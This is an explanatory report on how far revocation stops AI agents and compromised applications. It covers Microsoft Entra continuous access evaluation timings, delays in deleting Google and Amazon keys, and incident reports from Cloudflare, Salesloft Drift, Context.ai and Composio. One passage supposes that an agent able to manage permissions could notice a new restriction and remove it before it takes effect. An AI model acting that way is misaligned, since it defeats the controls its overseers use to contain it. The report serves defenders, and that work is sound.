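Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* describes a command that marks a service principal as compromised, which causes Entra to revoke its access. In 2026 Microsoft promoted this risk event as a quick way to stop a suspicious application.

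Revocation alone may only interrupt an agent that signs in as itself, because the agent could sign in again without anyone's help if it still has a working secret. To prevent this, an administrator needs a Conditional Access policy that blocks risky service principals. But Microsoft limits such policies to applications registered in the organisation's own directory and used only there, so they don't cover outside companies' agents. For those, disabling the service principal is more dependable, although any tokens they already have may keep working until they expire.

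### What each action stops

The table shows how these rules apply to common clean-up actions in Entra. "CAE services" means services that receive the relevant events, provided the agent also supports CAE.

| Action | Stops now or within minutes | Stops when tokens expire | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset a user's password | Her access tokens at CAE services | Her access tokens elsewhere | Applications' own permissions; some refresh tokens |
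| Revoke a user's sessions | Her refresh tokens; her access tokens at CAE services | Her access tokens elsewhere | Applications' own permissions; sessions that other applications created |
| Remove a grant | New tokens with those permissions | Tokens that already carry them | Other grants, application permissions and roles |
| Disable an application | New tokens; Graph tokens, if the application qualifies for CAE | Other access tokens | Keys and tokens from other providers |
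| Delete an application's key | New sign-ins with that key | Tokens obtained with that key | The application's other credentials |
| Remove a role | Access at services that look up roles for each request | Rights that a service reads from the token | The same role through another assignment or group |
| Disable an agent blueprint | New tokens for its agents | Probably tokens the agents already have | Agents that don't use the blueprint |

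Microsoft's lists of CAE events don't include removing a grant, a key or a role, so the table entries for those actions are inferences from how self-contained tokens work. A team that needs to be certain about an entry should test it.

After a password reset, a service may reject the agent's access token within minutes, but a hosted application's refresh token can survive when a user changes her own password. Microsoft's documents don't make clear whether Entra would then accept that refresh token or ask the user to sign in, so revoking her sessions as well is safer.

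When a user signs in to a web application through Entra, the application usually creates its own session. Microsoft says that Entra can't directly revoke that session, and that the application might never send the user back to Entra while the session is valid. An agent working in the user's browser could therefore keep using the application after an administrator has disabled the user's account. To prevent this, someone has to end the session in the application itself. Entra can automatically remove users from some connected applications, but that process typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes and ends existing sessions only if the application supports doing so.

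Azure's storage service isn't one of the four services named in Microsoft's main documentation on Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), according to Insinuator. If an administrator disables Dana's assistant, it may therefore still be able to use an existing storage token until the token expires.

Google and GitHub follow different rules, so an administrator can't carry over what she knows from Entra:

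| Action | Stops | Continues |
|---|---|---|
| Change a Google password | Access and refresh tokens of applications with mail scopes | Apps Script tokens; possibly tokens for files alone |
| Delete an OAuth app's GitHub token | The app's requests with that token | Webhooks that the app set up |
| Revoke a fine-grained GitHub token's access to an organisation | That token's access there | SSH keys that someone created with the token |
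| Remove an employee from a GitHub organisation | Her OAuth apps' access through her membership | GitHub Apps that she installed for the organisation |

If the clean-up misses a traditional GitHub OAuth token, expiry won't end its access later.

### Disabling Entra agents

Disabling an agent identity stops it from getting new tokens but keeps its record, and disabling a blueprint should do the same for all its agents. Microsoft's instructions don't cover tokens that the agents already hold, so it is safer to assume that these work until they expire.

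Stopping every agent in an organisation takes three Conditional Access policies, because agents can get tokens in three ways:

- The first policy blocks agents that sign in with their own identities.
- The second blocks agents that use the separate user accounts some of them have.
- The third blocks people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf.

If an administrator applies only the first policy, an agent could still act for an employee who signs in to it. The policies don't prevent anyone from creating new agents, but those agents can't get tokens while the policies are in force.

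Older agents that are ordinary service principals must be handled separately. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities might encourage teams to build new agents as ordinary applications, which are harder to recognise. A long block could therefore cause the next inventory to miss more agents.

### A control that lists its exceptions

Buildkite, a company whose service builds and tests software, added a button in 2026 that revokes OAuth access across an organisation. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* is unusually clear about what the button leaves alone:

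- personal API tokens
- agent tokens, which in Buildkite belong to the programs that run builds
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without refresh tokens
- access to other organisations
- any access that users authorise after the administrator confirms the action

This list is more useful to an administrator than a promise to revoke "all access", because each item is something to check next. The last exception is easy to overlook. Affected integrations stop working until users authorise them again, so an employee who sees an error and clicks "reconnect" could restore a suspicious agent's access within minutes. Revocation also runs in the background, so it continues after the administrator confirms it.

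### Revocation in protocols for agents

Buildkite's button also ends connections to its remote MCP server, because those connections use OAuth. However, *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that some MCP servers have no authorization framework. In its example, a user has to copy a fixed API key into the agent's settings to connect it to such a service. There is then no OAuth token to revoke, so someone has to delete the key at the service that issued it.

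Even with OAuth, ending an agent's connection to an MCP server doesn't necessarily cancel the server's own token for the service behind it.

Chen and colleagues' analysis is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. It describes problems but doesn't propose solutions. One of the main problems it describes is that OAuth revocation handles one token at a time. If malware infects an employee's laptop, a security team might need to revoke thousands of tokens, and no standard command covers all the tokens of one user or application. Some providers have built their own commands, but each works differently. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) is a separate draft aimed at this problem.

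Chen and colleagues also want users to be able to revoke a single task. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic, and it checks her calendar, the weather and nearby parks. She should be able to say "cancel the picnic planning" and end all the permissions and pending actions for that task without affecting the assistant's other work.

At present, the assistant's developer would have to record which tokens belong to which task, and some tokens may belong to more than one. If the assistant uses one calendar token for both the picnic and a work meeting, revoking it breaks the meeting task, while keeping it leaves the picnic task with access. Giving each task its own tokens would solve that part of the problem, but there would be many more tokens to issue and track.

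Pending actions are harder to stop, as in Zhu and Wang's hotel example. If the assistant has already sent a booking request, the park's system would have to identify the request as part of the picnic and reject it.

The draft also describes a problem for agents that work across companies. A supplier that receives a request from a manufacturer's agent may not want to contact the manufacturer's systems each time to check for revocation. Chen and colleagues ask for a stated limit on how old the supplier's revocation information may be, and for the supplier to refuse access once the information is older than that. With a limit of five minutes, for example, both companies would know that a revoked agent could keep working for at most five minutes.

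### Intended behaviour and actual behaviour

Product documents describe what a company intends its controls to do, and they can fall out of date. In its instructions for revoking a user's access, Microsoft still says it is working to bring continuous access evaluation (CAE) to Office 365 applications, but according to Insinuator, CAE has been generally available since January 2022. An administrator who read only those instructions could underestimate what the product does.

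Documents can also make revocation seem faster or more complete than it is. A page may describe CAE accurately, but the agent may not support it. ERNW measured delays of seconds to several minutes for events that Microsoft describes as near real time, and incident reports include tokens that a provider refused to revoke. Product documents are still the best guide to which access paths a control should close, but only a test or a log can show that it closed them for a particular agent.

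## Laboratory measurements of access after revocation

A tester can measure how long a token keeps working after revocation by continuing to use it until the service refuses it. In *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), ERNW describes a similar test in detail. ERNW counted the Microsoft services that support continuous access evaluation (CAE) and timed how quickly four of them reacted to changes in a user's account.

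### How many Microsoft services support CAE

Microsoft's main documentation names four services: Exchange Online, SharePoint Online, Teams and Microsoft Graph. ERNW looked for others by asking Entra for an access token to each Microsoft service on a public list. Each request stated that the client could handle CAE. If the service supported CAE too, the token came back with this claim:

```
"xms_cc": ["cp1"]
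```

Entra issued tokens for 780 services. ERNW couldn't read 40 of the tokens because they were encrypted. Of the other 740, 33 (about 4.5%) had the claim. Even if all 40 encrypted tokens had it too, the total would be 73 of 780 (about 9%).

The percentage probably understates how common CAE is in everyday use, because it counts an obscure internal component as much as Exchange. Four of the 33 have "Teams" in their names, and another is a test copy of a service already on the list. Graph also provides access to many other services, so an agent that reads files through Graph can no longer read them that way when Graph rejects its token.

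ERNW found no sign of CAE in Azure Storage (which Dana's assistant can use), Azure Key Vault (which stores secrets) or Azure Resource Manager (which controls cloud machines).

Microsoft's central list is also out of date because it omits services that now support CAE. ERNW found the claim in tokens for Azure DevOps, which agrees with Wong's announcement that Azure DevOps supports CAE. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended CAE to Power Platform, its tools for building business applications, in August 2026. Other companies can't add CAE to their own services, because Microsoft offers no public interface for it.

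Even at a service that supports CAE, a given token may not be covered. The client chooses with each token request whether to ask for a CAE token or an ordinary one, and Entra doesn't require a CAE token. ERNW examined traffic from Microsoft's own admin website and found that part of the site used an ordinary token for Graph. An agent's developer may also have requested ordinary tokens without knowing there was a choice. The "Is CAE Token" field in Entra's sign-in logs shows administrators which kind Entra issued.

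### How quickly four services responded

For the speed tests, ERNW got a CAE token for a test user and ran a script that used it every ten seconds. A tester then triggered an event, such as disabling the user's account, and recorded the time until the service first refused the token. ERNW did this three times for each of eight events at each of the four services, for 96 measurements in all. The table gives the shortest and longest times from each set of three, in minutes and seconds.

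| Event | SharePoint | Teams | Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator deletes the user | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–1:30 | 0:10–0:20 | 0:40–1:30 |
| Administrator disables the user | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20 | 0:20–2:00 | 1:50–5:10 |
| User changes her password | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:30 | 0:20–5:00 | 1:10–5:00 |
| Administrator resets her password | 0:30–0:40 | 0:20–1:30 | 1:20–4:50 | 4:10–5:10 |
| Administrator turns on multifactor authentication | 0:30–0:40 | 0:20–2:00 | 0:40–5:00 | 4:50–5:10 |
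| Administrator revokes her refresh tokens | 0:20–0:30 | 0:10–0:20 | 0:50–5:00 | 2:50–5:00 |
| Entra rates her as high risk | 2:20–3:30 | 2:10–2:40 | 2:40–5:00 | 2:50–5:20 |
| Someone uses the token from a blocked network | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 |

SharePoint and Teams usually refused the token within 40 seconds. Graph was unpredictable, taking 20 seconds twice and five minutes once after a password change. Exchange often took about five minutes. All of these delays are within the 15 minutes that Microsoft allows for events to arrive, but Exchange's is long for "near real time".

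An administrator who suspects an agent might well first revoke the user's refresh tokens. Graph and Exchange then accepted the access token for another five minutes in four of the six measurements. Deleting the account, a drastic way to stop one agent, ended access much faster.

Excluding the network tests, 19 of the 42 results at Graph and Exchange fell between 4:50 and 5:20. ERNW suspects some internal mechanism but couldn't see the messages between Entra and the services.

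The tests also turned up some conditions that an administrator could easily overlook:

- **High risk.** If the user was already at high risk, a new high-risk event didn't end her access token even after 20 minutes. Marking the same user as compromised a second time may therefore do nothing.
- **Multifactor authentication.** Only an older setting for individual users triggered this event. Requiring multifactor authentication through Conditional Access, the usual method now, didn't trigger it, and neither did a user adding a new sign-in method.
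- **Reactivation.** When an administrator re-enabled an account, Entra issued new tokens at once, but the services went on refusing them for at least 15 minutes. Microsoft's documentation lists this delay among CAE's limitations. Someone who re-enables an account and sees an agent fail could wrongly conclude that its access has gone for good.

Network rules blocked the token at its first use outside the permitted network, as Microsoft documents. The same token still worked from inside that network, so a rule of this kind wouldn't stop an agent that runs there. ERNW also reports an immediate block for Teams, which its published script tests through a chat address, although Microsoft notes that the calls and chat services in Teams don't follow network rules.

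The times in the table run to the first refusal, but ERNW sometimes saw a service accept a later request, presumably because several servers handle the requests and don't all update together. All four services returned code 401 ("unauthorized"), but only Graph's error messages ever mentioned CAE, and Exchange's included no explanation. An agent's error log will therefore often show that a service refused a token but not why.

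### Tokens that last a day

CAE tokens can last up to 28 hours, but only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's count issued tokens that lasted much longer than the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Those tokens lasted about 21 to 27 hours. The seven services included Graph and Exchange, the two slowest to react. SharePoint's token lasted 80 minutes.

The longer lifetime matters most for changes that are not on Microsoft's list of events, such as removing a role. ERNW didn't test removing a role or a grant, although cleaning up after an agent will often involve both. It recommends that Microsoft add permission changes, such as the removal of roles or licences, to the list.

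Suppose Dana's assistant gets a 24-hour Graph token at 10:00 and she withdraws her consent at 10:05. If Graph relies on the permissions written in the token, the assistant can read her files until 10:00 the next day. With an ordinary token, it would lose access by 11:30. ERNW's results don't show whether Graph would detect the withdrawal before the token expires.

An administrator can avoid the problem with a Conditional Access setting called sign-in frequency, which makes users sign in again after a chosen period. Entra then limits CAE tokens to the usual 60 to 90 minutes, whatever the chosen period, and events can still end them early. The setting may interrupt an unattended agent, since nobody will be there to sign in.

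### An earlier comparison of two kinds of token

The sign-in frequency finding comes from Fabian Bader's *Continuous access evaluation* (2022), the main earlier test of Microsoft's system. Bader timed each account event once, at Graph only, sending a request every five seconds. He repeated the tests with ordinary tokens, which ERNW's published timings don't cover.

| Event | CAE token | Ordinary token |
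|---|---|---|
| Delete the user | Refused after 30 seconds | Refused after 36 seconds |
| Disable the user | Refused after 30 seconds | Refused after about 90 seconds |
| Change the password | Refused after 40 seconds | Still working after 15 minutes |
| Reset the password | Refused in under 30 seconds | Still working "for a long time" |
| Require multifactor authentication | Refused after about 4 minutes | Worked throughout |

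In Bader's tests, each run once four years ago, deleting or disabling the account ended both ordinary and CAE tokens, while setting a new password ended only the CAE token. If Graph still behaves this way, disabling the account is safer than changing the password when nobody knows which kind of token the user's agent has. ERNW's general statement that ordinary tokens survive such events would also be too broad, at least for Graph.

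Bader's result for multifactor authentication was the opposite of ERNW's. In 2022 the older setting did not end the token, but a Conditional Access policy did. Microsoft may have changed the system since, or the two tests may have differed in a way neither tester noticed. The phrase "multifactor authentication is enabled" in Microsoft's documentation is too vague for an administrator to know which action will end the token.

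He also removed a network from the trusted list while a token was in use. The first refusal came about 18 minutes later, and it took about an hour before Teams refused every request. ERNW's instant results were for rules already in force, so an administrator who writes a new network rule during an incident can expect a delay.

Graph refused a token ten seconds after Bader revoked the user's sessions, compared with 50 seconds to five minutes in ERNW's tests. That could mean Graph has become slower, but a single run in 2022 is too little evidence to tell. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a hobbyist's blog post from February 2026, describes disabling an Entra user twice. The user's token stopped working after about 9 seconds the first time and about 25 seconds the second. In the second run, the user had time to re-enable the account before the token stopped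 working.

### Deleted keys and changed permissions at Google and Amazon

An API key has no expiry date, so ending its access depends on deletion. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, tested whether deletion works for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, he created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes.

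The deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. During that time, Google's console no longer listed them and displayed a message that they could no longer make requests. Of all these tests, this one showed the clearest conflict between a product's own statement and a measurement.

One minute after a key was deleted, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Google copies the change to its servers gradually, so the result depends on which server a request reaches. An agent that automatically retries failed requests might keep working with little interruption during this period.

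The success rate also varied by location. Leon ran five more trials from machines in three Google regions. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% from both the eastern United States and western Europe, and 22% from South-East Asia. A team that tests a deleted key from one office could therefore misjudge how often it still works elsewhere.

Google's logs group rejected requests from all deleted keys under one label, `apikey:UNKNOWN`, so an investigator can't tell whether a suspicious agent is still trying its old key or a forgotten script is using another deleted key. Successful requests made with the deleted key appear separately.

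The delay seems avoidable, even at Google's scale. Leon found that deleted service account keys stopped working in about five seconds, and a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI models, in about a minute. Google closed his report as "won't fix", then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so it may since have shortened the delay.

Amazon's delays are much shorter. According to Hacking the Cloud, a reference site on cloud security, permission changes take effect in about four seconds. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* also describes a delay of a few seconds. Amazon documents the delay more openly than Google does in its console. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* has an entry for changes that "are not always immediately visible".

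| Change | Approximate delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a Google API key | 8–23 minutes | Leon, ten trials |
| Delete a newer Gemini key | 1 minute | Leon, number of trials not stated |
| Delete a Google service account key | 5 seconds | Leon, number of trials not stated |
| Disable a Google service account | 5 seconds | The February 2026 blog post, a few runs |
| Change permissions at Amazon | 4 seconds | Hacking the Cloud; the blog post's one run was consistent with it |

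A four-second delay matters most when an identity can edit its own permissions, because it could do more than send a few extra requests. It could notice a new restriction and remove it before it takes effect. Amazon has closed one such gap, so a deleted key can no longer create a replacement for itself. Hacking the Cloud reports that the others remain open. If an agent can manage permissions, a defender should use a restriction that the agent cannot remove, and then check that it is still there.

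Leon's figures and ERNW's are not directly comparable because Leon timed the last request that succeeded, while ERNW timed the first that failed. When a revoked key fails for some requests but still works for others, those two moments can be many minutes apart. Leon's method is better for clean-up because a defender needs to know when access has ended everywhere.

### Sessions at other websites

Many people use one account, such as Facebook or Google, to sign in to other websites and apps. In *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) studied what happens there after someone hijacks the main account and the owner takes it back. They tested 95 services that accepted Facebook sign-in (29 websites and 66 iPhone apps), using accounts they had created.

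Recovering the Facebook account usually left the user's sessions on other services open. Only seven of the 95 services signed the user out after a Facebook password reset, and two more required a fresh Facebook sign-in for every session. At the other 86, an intruder who was already signed in could remain signed in.

About 90% of the services themselves also gave the owner no option to end those sessions. For about 75%, the researchers found no way for the owner to recover fully from the attacks they tested. On five of the 29 websites, an intruder could also link a second Facebook account to the owner's account. This gave the intruder a new way in that still worked after a password change and after every session had been ended.

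Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed "single sign-off", an extension to the sign-in standard that would let the owner revoke access at every connected service at once. The OpenID events for ended sessions now provide part of this, but only when both systems support them.

*Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes a related problem within a single service. An intruder opens an account with the victim's email address and stays signed in. When the victim later resets the password and starts using the account, the intruder's session can remain open even though the old password no longer works.

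These studies concern human intruders, and many of the services will have changed since 2018. The results still matter for an agent that works in someone's browser, and they are consistent with Microsoft's warning that Entra can't directly end sessions that other applications create.

### How far the results apply to agents

ERNW describes the timings in its accompanying blog post as rough indications, because three measurements are too few for reliable statistics. All of them came from one test organisation. Timings for the same event at Graph ranged from 20 seconds to five minutes, which suggests that a fourth or fifth run could easily fall outside the ranges in the table. The count of 33 services is more reliable because it depends on reading a claim in each token, not on timing.

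A bigger limitation is that ERNW tested a user account. The results should apply reasonably well to an agent that acts for a signed-in user and asks for CAE tokens. They are weak evidence about an agent that signs in as itself, because Microsoft has a separate and narrower version of CAE for service principals. Office 365 IT Pros cites an August 2026 post in which Microsoft calls this version "instant revocation". Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) summarises Microsoft's guidance more cautiously. Both describe what the feature should do, and ERNW has no timings to check them against.

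The requests in these tests were also very small. ERNW's script repeatedly requested a user's profile or a list of conversations, and each request succeeded or failed immediately. An agent might instead have started a large export before anybody revoked its token, and polling with new requests can't show whether that export finished. In Santos-Grueiro's Kafka test, a write that the system had already authorised still went through after someone deleted the permission.

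## Incident reports: what clean-up missed

Several companies have published reports of clean-ups that left an intruder with working credentials. The reports on four incidents between 2023 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare what the intruder took, what the company removed first, what it missed, and how anyone found out.

| Incident | Authority taken | First clean-up | What it missed | How anyone found out |
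|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Thousands of credentials exposed in a breach at Okta | Replaced all but four | One service token and three service accounts | An automated alert about the intruder's own activity |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | OAuth tokens that a chat agent held for its customers | Revoked the tokens for Salesforce | Tokens for email; keys inside the stolen data | Google's continuing investigation; a customer's search of the stolen data |
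| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | OAuth tokens that an AI tool held for its users | Shut down the tool's servers | The theft of the tokens | Information from Vercel, which had suffered a break-in |
| Composio, 2026 | Tokens and keys stored for other companies' agents | Revoked users' GitHub tokens | Composio's own API keys; tokens and keys for other services | Investigations by Composio and a customer |

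In all four cases an outsider stole the credentials, and no agent misused its own access. The Cloudflare case has the most precise timeline, though it doesn't involve AI agents.

### Cloudflare and four credentials it thought were unused

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, uses Okta's software to manage employees' sign-ins. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare discovered that someone had used a token stolen from Okta to enter its systems. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues wrote that a quick response had contained the attack. Within four weeks, an intruder was trying other credentials from the same breach.

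Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, published in February 2024, explain what had gone wrong. Cloudflare meant to replace all of the thousands of exposed credentials but missed four, because staff wrongly believed that nothing used them:

- a token for a service called Moveworks, which gave remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian systems (its wiki, bug tracker and source code)
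- an account for a service called Smartsheet, with administrator rights over the bug tracker
- an account with access to the source code
- an account for a separate Amazon cloud environment that held no customer data

Prince and colleagues don't give an exact total for the exposed credentials. Their figure of more than 5,000 is for the production credentials that Cloudflare replaced after the second intrusion.

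The intruder got into the wiki and bug tracker on 15 November with the Moveworks token and the Smartsheet account. The next day, they created a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On 22 November, they installed a remote-control program on the Atlassian server. By then, replacing the four missed credentials would no longer have been enough to shut the intruder out.

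Cloudflare noticed only when the intruder changed an account's rights:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 15:58 | The intruder adds the Smartsheet account to an administrator group |
| 16:00 | An automated alert reaches the security team |
| 16:35 | Cloudflare deactivates the Smartsheet account |
| 17:23 | Cloudflare finds and deactivates the account that the intruder created |
| 24 November, 10:44 | Last known activity by the intruder |
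| 11:59 | Cloudflare removes the remote-control program |

The intruder was therefore still active 18 hours after Cloudflare closed the account that had set off the alert. A test of the Smartsheet account at 16:36 would have correctly shown that it no longer worked, but it would not have checked the other two routes.

The intruder also read bug-tracker tickets about replacing secrets and responding to the Okta breach, so clean-up notes need the same protection as evidence.

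In its second clean-up, Cloudflare replaced every production credential instead of judging which ones mattered. It also examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in its global network. The main effort lasted until 5 January. Few organisations could do that much work, but deleting an unused credential takes very little. If staff believe that nothing uses a credential, they should delete it instead of leaving it off the list of credentials to replace.

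### Salesloft Drift and the tokens outside Salesforce

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* relays the company's explanation of how an intruder got in. Between March and June 2025, the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens Drift held for its customers.

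From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used those tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. The reports contain no sign that this revocation failed, but Drift also held tokens for other services.

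Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published Google's findings on 26 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, repeating Salesloft's assurance that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. They corrected this two days later, reporting that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

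Google then revoked the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The email tokens had apparently stayed valid about eight days longer than the Salesforce ones, although Google doesn't report any misuse during that time.

The stolen data also contained credentials, and Larsen and colleagues think collecting them was the intruder's main aim. For example, on 17 August the intruder took just over three minutes to export the text of support cases from Cloudflare, another Drift customer, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

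Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the breach on 23 August, three days after revoking Drift's tokens. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers can paste into support cases. The customers who owned them may never have used Drift. Cloudflare replaced each token when it found it and saw no suspicious activity involving any of them. But the intruder had held them for more than a week, and revoking Drift's tokens had not disabled them.

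### Context.ai, Vercel and a product that no longer existed

Context.ai makes AI tools for businesses. In June 2025 it also released a consumer product, AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 it found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to investigate, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down both the environment and the consumer product.

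A token copied from a product's server can keep working after both are shut down. In its *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, Context.ai said that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. It learned this from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, and from further checks of its own. The intruder appeared to have used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

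At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's consumer product with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself wasn't a customer, so a list of Context.ai's business customers would not have included it.

Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and reached Vercel's internal systems. The intruder could then decrypt the environment variables that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. These can include API keys and database passwords, so one employee's grant to an AI tool had exposed other companies' credentials.

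Vercel's list of affected customers also grew when it searched its logs more widely and found a small number of accounts beyond the limited group it had first warned. It told customers to replace their exposed keys before deleting projects or accounts, because the keys could still open their production systems after deletion. Vercel declared its own clean-up complete on 16 October, almost six months after it disclosed the incident.

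Vercel published the Google application ID for Context.ai so that other administrators could search for it. Vercel warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

Vercel traces the incident to the breach at Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both explanations can be true, but neither company explains how an OAuth token led to the takeover of an entire Google account, which is more than a token normally allows.

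They also don't give the date the intruder first used the token, so it isn't clear how much of this access came after Context.ai's March clean-up. The security company Trend Micro dates the start of the intrusion to about February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai.

### Composio, which stored tokens for agents

Composio is a connector service, so an agent that uses it depends on two separate credentials:

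```
customer's agent ──(Composio API key)──> Composio ──(user's token or key)──> GitHub, Gmail, …
```

As with any token vault, cancelling the first credential doesn't cancel the second.

On 21 May 2026, Composio (2026) disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems through an internal AI tool that monitored them for faults. It listed the connections it knew had leaked, which total 5,042. Of these, 5,001 were to GitHub, 12 were to Gmail, and the rest were to about two dozen other services. Composio puts the leaked connections at 0.3% of its active total, which implies about 1.7 million active connections.

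Composio revoked all users' GitHub tokens, including those not on the list. But over the next few days it found that other credentials might have leaked too, and it repeatedly widened its advice:

| Pacific time | What Composio announced or did |
|---|---|
| 23 May, 5:00 am | Warned that Composio API keys might have leaked |
| 23 May, 6:50 am | Announced that it was revoking the API keys most at risk |
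| 23 May, 1:19 pm | Advised customers to ask their own users to revoke the tokens and keys for their connected accounts |
| 23 May, 11:00 pm | Began deleting every Composio API key created before 11:00 pm on 22 May |
| 24 May, 7:21 am | Reported that it had revoked the OAuth tokens it could across about 100 services |
| 24 May, 12:53 pm | Added that it had revoked API keys at the few services that allowed it |
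| 25 May, 4:30 am | Disclosed that one leaked GitHub token had given access to its own production code |
| 25 May, 6:10 pm | Reported that it had contacted outside providers about keys that might have leaked |

The keys most at risk were 5,241 Composio API keys in a cache that the intruder "likely had access to". Composio never confirmed that the intruder had copied them. A leaked key could have exposed users' access tokens, because Composio's API could at the time return them if the customer had turned off a masking setting. Composio later blocked this for everyone.

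A customer who read the bulletin only on the first day would have concluded that the problem mostly concerned GitHub. Composio also changed one of its answers about which connections the breach had affected. Early on 24 May, Composio ended the answer by saying it had revoked every affected connection. By that afternoon, it had added that the impact beyond those connections was not known.

The intruder had also used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to open emailed sign-in links and enter other internal systems. Composio revoked the tokens, but revoking a mail token doesn't by itself end a session already opened with a link from that mailbox. Composio warned other companies to check whether the intruder had done the same to them.

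### Why deleting a connection didn't cancel the token

According to *Delete a connected account*, a page of Composio's documentation from before the incident, deleting an account marked it as deleted in Composio's database and stopped agents from using it through Composio. But Composio didn't ask Google or GitHub to revoke access, so an intruder with a copy of the token could still present it to them directly.

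Nine days before it disclosed the breach, Composio introduced a separate command that asks the provider to revoke a connection's tokens. Composio's *New Endpoint* (2026) tells customers to use this command before deleting the connection. The command works only on active connections, so a customer who deletes the connection first may lose this way of revoking its tokens.

Even when the command succeeds, it may revoke only some of the tokens, because some providers offer no way to revoke a refresh token. Going by Composio's description, the reply could then look like this invented example:

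```
{
  "revoked_tokens": ["access_token"],
  "connected_account": { "status": "REVOKED" }
}
```

The list doesn't include the refresh token, which may still work even though the status suggests that the connection is finished. Composio tells customers to read the list every time. An empty list means the connection was already marked as revoked and Composio sent nothing to the provider.

Composio has since added an option to revoke tokens as part of deletion. A later version of Composio's *Delete a connected account* describes this as an irreversible background job. O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, confirms that the option was still off by default in September. That may be sensible for everyday use, since with revocation on, someone who deletes a connection by mistake would have to ask the user to authorise it again, but it is the wrong default in an emergency.

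O'Leary also describes a newer arrangement in which a customer controls the key that encrypts its users' credentials. He writes that revoking this key makes every credential "dead immediately". That should be true of the encrypted copies Composio stores, but the provider would still accept a decrypted token that an intruder had already copied.

### Tokens and keys that Composio couldn't revoke

Composio couldn't revoke some connections, which it estimated at "under 5%" of the total. If the total means all active connections, that could be as many as 84,000. Composio doesn't make clear whether the figure includes users' API keys, most of which it couldn't revoke either.

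Google refused some of Composio's revocation requests, replying that the tokens were "not revocable" even though they still passed Google's validity check. Composio says this happened in two situations. In one, a Google Workspace administrator had consented to the application for the organisation, so the administrator had to remove it in the Workspace console. In the other, someone had deleted or disabled the application's registration at Google. Deleting a suspicious application's registration before revoking its tokens could therefore make the tokens harder to revoke.

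API keys were a bigger problem. At first Composio told customers it couldn't revoke any of the keys users had given it for other services. It later revoked keys at a few services, including Vercel, Cloudflare and Buildkite. For most of the others, the user had to sign in and delete the key. Composio also asked more than 50 providers, including OpenAI, Notion and Shopify, to find and cancel exposed keys themselves, partly because it often had no direct way to contact the keys' owners.

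Composio recommended deleting all connections that used an API key, but elsewhere in the same bulletin it warned that deletion might not cancel a credential and told customers to replace the key as well. A customer who followed only the first recommendation could have deleted the connection but left the key working.

### What Hyperagent checked for itself

Hyperagent's AI agents used Composio to reach customers' accounts, and its *Composio Security Incident* (2026) gives the company's own timeline of the breach. Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach affected a small number of Hyperagent customers' GitHub tokens. Hyperagent warned those customers the next day. On 23 May, its own investigation found more unusual activity in its Composio account, and it turned off every integration that used Composio.

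By then Composio had told Hyperagent that tokens might have been exposed from as early as 06:00 UTC on 21 May. Composio's public bulletin asked customers to check their GitHub activity from 1:05 am Pacific time (08:05 UTC). Anyone who relied only on the bulletin would have missed the first two hours of possible exposure.

Hyperagent also checked that the OAuth tokens Composio reported revoking were revoked. It is the only company in these four incidents that reports independently checking another company's revocations. It doesn't explain how it did this or how many tokens it checked. The check covered only the tokens Composio had been able to revoke.

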